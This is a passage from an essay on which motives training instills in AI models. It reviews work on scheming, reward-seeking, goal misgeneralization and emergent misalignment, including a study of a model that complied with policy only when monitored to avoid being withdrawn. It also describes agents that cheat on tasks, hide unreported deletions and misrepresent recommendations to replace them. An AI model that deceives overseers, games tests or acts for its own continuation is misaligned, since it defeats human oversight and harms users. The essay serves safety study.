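*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) combines these considerations. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the model's actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes lead to reward. A motive is "fit" if acting on it tends to give that motive influence over the model's behaviour once the model is deployed. The framework also includes an implicit prior, which covers whatever makes some motives more likely than others, apart from the behaviour they cause.

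One example is a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on a score from another model. Three classes of motive could earn the agent the maximum reward.

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence over the model's future behaviour, for its own sake.
- Schemers want such influence as a means to a long-term goal.
- "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce high-reward behaviour.

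The motives that developers intend are usually not the fittest, because rewards contain mistakes. If a test is wrong, an agent that writes correct code fails it, while one that writes whatever the test accepts passes. But Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to continue until only the fittest motives are left. They think many current models finish training without attempting some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because the pretrained model was unlikely to try them. Intended motives could survive for the same reason.

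Fitness-seekers are a broader group that includes the reward-seekers in Carlsmith's classification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want reward for the whole episode from those that want it for a single action, and both from "influence-seekers", which want to remain in use even at the expense of reward. Developers could tell some of them apart by truthfully offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept it, while an influence-seeker would refuse because it would expect the developers to replace it if it accepted.

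All three classes can earn the maximum reward, so selection by behaviour doesn't determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris list the counting argument among the considerations that might, since there are far more long-term goals than ways to seek fitness. A commenter objected, it seems rightly, that counting arguments are invalid unless they are based on the prior of neural networks. In the reinforcement learning example, schemers could have a million possible goals and honest models only one, but if the starting model acts on any of the million goals 1% of the time, training starts with schemers at 1%, however many goals they could have.

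Redwood Research suggests one reason why the prior might favour fitness-seekers. A schemer needs machinery that makes it seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never gives the model an occasion to stop seeking reward, this machinery goes unused and may gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. Reward alone wouldn't remove the machinery, however, because it doesn't lower reward when unused. Something else would have to remove it, such as weight decay or later learning that overwrites the same weights.

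Developers' own tests could make scheming more likely. If a reward-seeker reveals itself in an honest test, its developers may retrain it until it passes. Redwood Research warns that this could replace a visible reward-seeker with an influence-seeker or a schemer, both of which have a reason to look safe. The result would then depend on when the developers ran the test and how they responded to a failure, as well as on the network's prior.

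## Which motives do language models learn when several earn the same reward?

Researchers can test the inductive bias of training directly by rewarding two motives equally, then putting the model in a situation where they lead to different behaviour. CoinRun, the video game in which agents learned to go right, is an early example.

### Going right or getting the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to cross a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and carried on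 to the end of the level.

The mistake became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere.

People who worry about scheming can point to the original failure, in which agents earned high reward without wanting what the reward measured, and remained skilful while pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues conclude that whether an agent learns such a substitute goal depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm.

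Critics of the counting argument point out that including a few training levels with a moved coin corrected the agents' behavior. A huge number of strange rules fit every training level, including those few, but would make an agent do something other than fetch the coin in new levels. If the number of rules decided what agents learn, these agents should have learned one of the strange ones. They learned to fetch the coin, presumably because the strange rules are more complicated.

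The correction is good evidence against counting functions, but it worked because the two goals no longer earned the same reward. An agent that always goes right misses most of the moved coins and loses up to 2% of its reward, a difference SGD can act on. Extra variety doesn't put a schemer at the same disadvantage, since a schemer can pass harder tests too. The CoinRun agents were also far too simple to scheme, as Byrnes pointed out.

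Even in games, a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to pick between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are about equally short in English, so their lengths wouldn't have predicted such a strong preference.

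### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models can also learn something much broader than their training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this effect, known as "emergent misalignment". Other researchers have produced it with incorrect advice, with cheating on harmless tasks, and even with data in which each example looks innocent.

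A model could fit Betley and colleagues' training data by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or by becoming harmful in general. Nothing in the data favours the general solution, so the tendency to learn it must come from the model or the training process.

Domingues and colleagues checked that fine-tuning alone doesn't cause broad misbehaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost none.

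Researchers disagree about why models learn the general solution. One explanation is that the model learned something like a badly behaved character in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens it. Another is that the model infers an intention or a context from the data. A third, which Soligo and colleagues have explored, is based on properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods.

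One could show that the general solution is simpler for a pretrained model by measuring how far the weights have to move before each solution fits the data equally well, or by disturbing the trained weights and seeing which solution's error rises faster. The second measurement is close to what the learning coefficient describes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides a less direct test, using 29 learning-rate schedules. None of them produced a model that fitted the training data at least as well and also behaved better in general. If the narrow solution were just as easy to reach, one might expect at least one schedule to produce it, though the test covered only one model and one kind of data.

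Whatever the explanation, the starting model must matter a great deal. Examples of insecure code contain nothing about violence or human extinction, so a network with random weights couldn't learn to talk about either from them. A pretrained model has already learned about both. To judge which of two dispositions is simpler for a language model, we therefore need to know how easily it can reach each one from what it has already learned, and we can't infer that from the biases of untrained networks.

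An optimist could say that these models learned a disposition that applies everywhere rather than one that applies only to code. If the same is true of good behaviour, a model trained to be honest under supervision should be honest in general. But a schemer's long-term goal also applies everywhere, and that goal leads it to behave differently in training and afterwards. The models in these experiments also misbehave openly, which a schemer would avoid.

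Another reason for caution comes from work cited by Domingues and colleagues, in which some attempts to remove the misbehaviour only hid it. The models then passed standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

The effect may also be less general than it first seemed. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed, such as deception, discrimination or dangerous advice. In an experiment reported in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, mainly because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Some of what looks like a preference for a broad character may therefore be a response to superficial features of the data.

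### Obeying always or only when watched

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) created a tie between motives that is much closer to the one in the counting argument. They used reinforcement learning to make a language model follow company policies that limit how much it helps some users. In a sales task, for instance, the policy was to recommend an expensive plan even to customers who needed only the free one.

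The researchers monitored every episode that counted towards the reward, so a model that always followed the policy would have earned exactly the same as one that followed it only when monitored. To see which they had produced, they compared how often the model complied with and without monitoring.

Before this training, they had given the model traits including a goal of helping as many people as possible over time and a tendency to treat rules as means to an end. They never showed it examples of complying only when watched. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between monitored and unmonitored compliance after training began, averaged over four runs per task.

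| Task | Before reinforcement learning | When rewarded behaviour stopped improving | Near the end of a longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending the expensive plan | 10 | 95 | 96 |
| Skipping code fixes for free users | 1 | 61 | 66 |
| Sending sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 | 43 | 10 |

The last column comes from smaller samples, so small differences from the column before it mean little.

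The model's written reasoning also changed during reinforcement learning. When it complied under monitoring, it reasoned about the consequences of oversight in 2% to 26% of cases before the training, depending on the task, and in 92% to 100% afterwards. It typically reasoned that if a reviewer caught it breaking the policy, the company might withdraw it, and it could no longer help anyone. This reasoning has the structure of scheming as Carlsmith defines it, although the goal is benign. The percentages come from an automatic classifier, whose labels the researchers hadn't yet checked against human judgements.

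A control model without the traits went through the same reinforcement learning. It developed no gap in two of the three tasks. In the sales task, its four runs ended with gaps of 39, 31, 12 and 6 points, while every run of the prepared model ended above 90.

The sales task is especially informative because the control started with the larger gap, 35 points against 10. Before training, the control mostly complied because the policy told it to, while the prepared model mostly complied to avoid being withdrawn, so that it could go on helping people. Reinforcement learning made both models comply more often, and seems to have strengthened the reasoning each already had. Unlike following the policy, avoiding withdrawal is a reason to comply only under observation.

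This points to the starting model as the main cause, since both models received the same reward and were trained with the same algorithm. A strong general bias in SGD toward schemers should have made the control a schemer too, and a strong general bias against them should have closed the gap in the prepared model. The result also fits the earlier calculation for equally rewarded outcomes, in which the outcome that is more common at the start tends to increase its lead when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used no such penalty.

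The comparison depends mostly on the sales task. The control complied in 96% of the sensitive-question episodes from the start, with or without monitoring, so there was little for training to change. In the coding task, it rarely detected whether anyone was monitoring it. The control also had far less preparatory training than the other model, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the traits from that of the extra training. For each task, they had chosen beforehand the wording of the users' requests that produced the most scheming-like reasoning.

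When the researchers repeated the sales task with other open models, whether the result replicated depended on the model family. With Qwen3.8-27B, the gap rose from 3 points to at least 96 in three of four runs, though in one of the two runs whose reasoning they examined, the model mostly complied because it was following the policy. With the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the average gap fell from 31 points to 25. The Nemotron models did not reproduce the result. The same recipe and reward thus led to different dispositions in different pretrained models, as one would expect if the outcome depends heavily on the starting point.

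A weaker general bias could still exist. In the sensitive-question task, the gap shrank from 43 points to about 10 with further training, because the model began to comply even when nobody was monitoring it, though the reward gave it no reason to. Perhaps a habit that training reinforces often enough spreads to situations where its original reason doesn't apply. In the sales task the gap persisted, and the runs lasted only 20 steps, so we can't tell what would happen in a very long run.

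The study also doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a starting model. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues argue that each trait could plausibly arise that way, but they chose the traits because they expected them to lead to this behaviour.

### How often do current models scheme?

Unmodified models rarely scheme in tests. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hopman and colleagues put AI agents in realistic situations and found that scheming was rare and brittle unless the instructions encouraged it. In one scenario, an agent had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro misrepresented the recommendation in about 3% of runs with ordinary instructions and about 90% when the researchers added a prompt encouraging the model to act on its own initiative.

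The same scenario also shows that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' models learned only a limited disposition. Their prepared model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards. The habit of complying only when watched carried over between the three company-policy tasks, but it didn't become a general willingness to deceive people in order to survive.

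Developers have also tried to train scheming away. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained a model in situations where honesty conflicted with completing a task. They rewarded only honesty, and by the end the model was honest in every training environment. But in separate tests, it still sometimes deceived people to finish a task.

One researcher who discussed this result thought earlier reinforcement learning had given the model a preference for finishing tasks that was too strong for the new training to remove. If so, this is another case in which a disposition from an earlier stage survived because the later reward no longer penalized it. But a preference for finishing the current task is not a long-term goal, so the result doesn't show that the model was a schemer.

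### Why cheating is not scheming

Cheating is much more common than scheming in current models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the percentage of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

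These figures measure what agents do, but scheming depends on why they do it. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent could do that because it cares only about completing the task, or because training has rewarded careless shortcuts. Neither explanation requires a goal beyond the task.

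A schemer has a reason not to cheat in this way, since cheating would risk its long-term goal for almost no benefit. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs could be honest, or it could be a schemer that is careful to look honest. Ranking models by how often they cheat therefore doesn't rank them by how likely they are to be schemers.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a similar distinction. It uses "cheating" to mean acting outside the rules or scope of a task, without assuming that the model meant to deceive. Every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers questioned the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

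Some agents hide what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. This behaviour is closer to scheming, but an agent may conceal a shortcut only to get credit for its current task.

Cheating rates are still evidence about how training selects motives. AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, and concludes that the details of training have a large influence. The variation in cheating rates among Google's models is consistent with this. If a universal bias of SGD determined how models respond to opportunities to cheat, we would expect the rates to be more similar.

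The rates also depend on how researchers test for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts under ordinary instructions. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found it in only 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. The percentages have different denominators, but the difference is still large. Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences. The strictest instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more.

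Other agents' behavior can matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any work by others. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. A single cheating rate for a model is therefore an average over the circumstances the tester chose.

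### What a low rate can rule out

Low rates are good evidence against clumsy schemers, but their strength as evidence against capable ones depends on how often those schemers mistake a test for a real opportunity. Suppose we start with a 25% probability that a model is a schemer, which is close to Carlsmith's estimate, and assume that it is otherwise honest and never misbehaves. We then stage 1,000 opportunities to misbehave, and the model behaves well every time. If a schemer would misbehave whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity, the probabilities are as follows.

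| How often a test would fool the schemer | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Probability that the model is a schemer after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 23% |

A perfect record almost rules out a schemer that falls for one test in a hundred, but it hardly changes the probability of one that falls for one in ten thousand. A schemer might also pass up some real opportunities because they are too risky or offer too little, which would make a perfect record even weaker evidence.

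Most current models may be honest in the relevant sense, or they may be unable to scheme well. We can't tell which from test results unless the tests would fool a model that could scheme. Low rates of scheming among models that can't scheme well are therefore weak evidence about what training will select later.

This problem has already occurred in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' models. The researchers knew that these models behaved differently when unmonitored, and ran standard safety tests on them. The models scored about the same as the original on truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. A few other measures did change, including honesty under pressure in the main model, but the researchers thought these changes were unlikely to make a developer reject the model or investigate it in depth. They had detected the difference in behaviour by directly comparing monitored and unmonitored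 episodes, which worked because the model didn't suspect that the unmonitored episodes were also a test.
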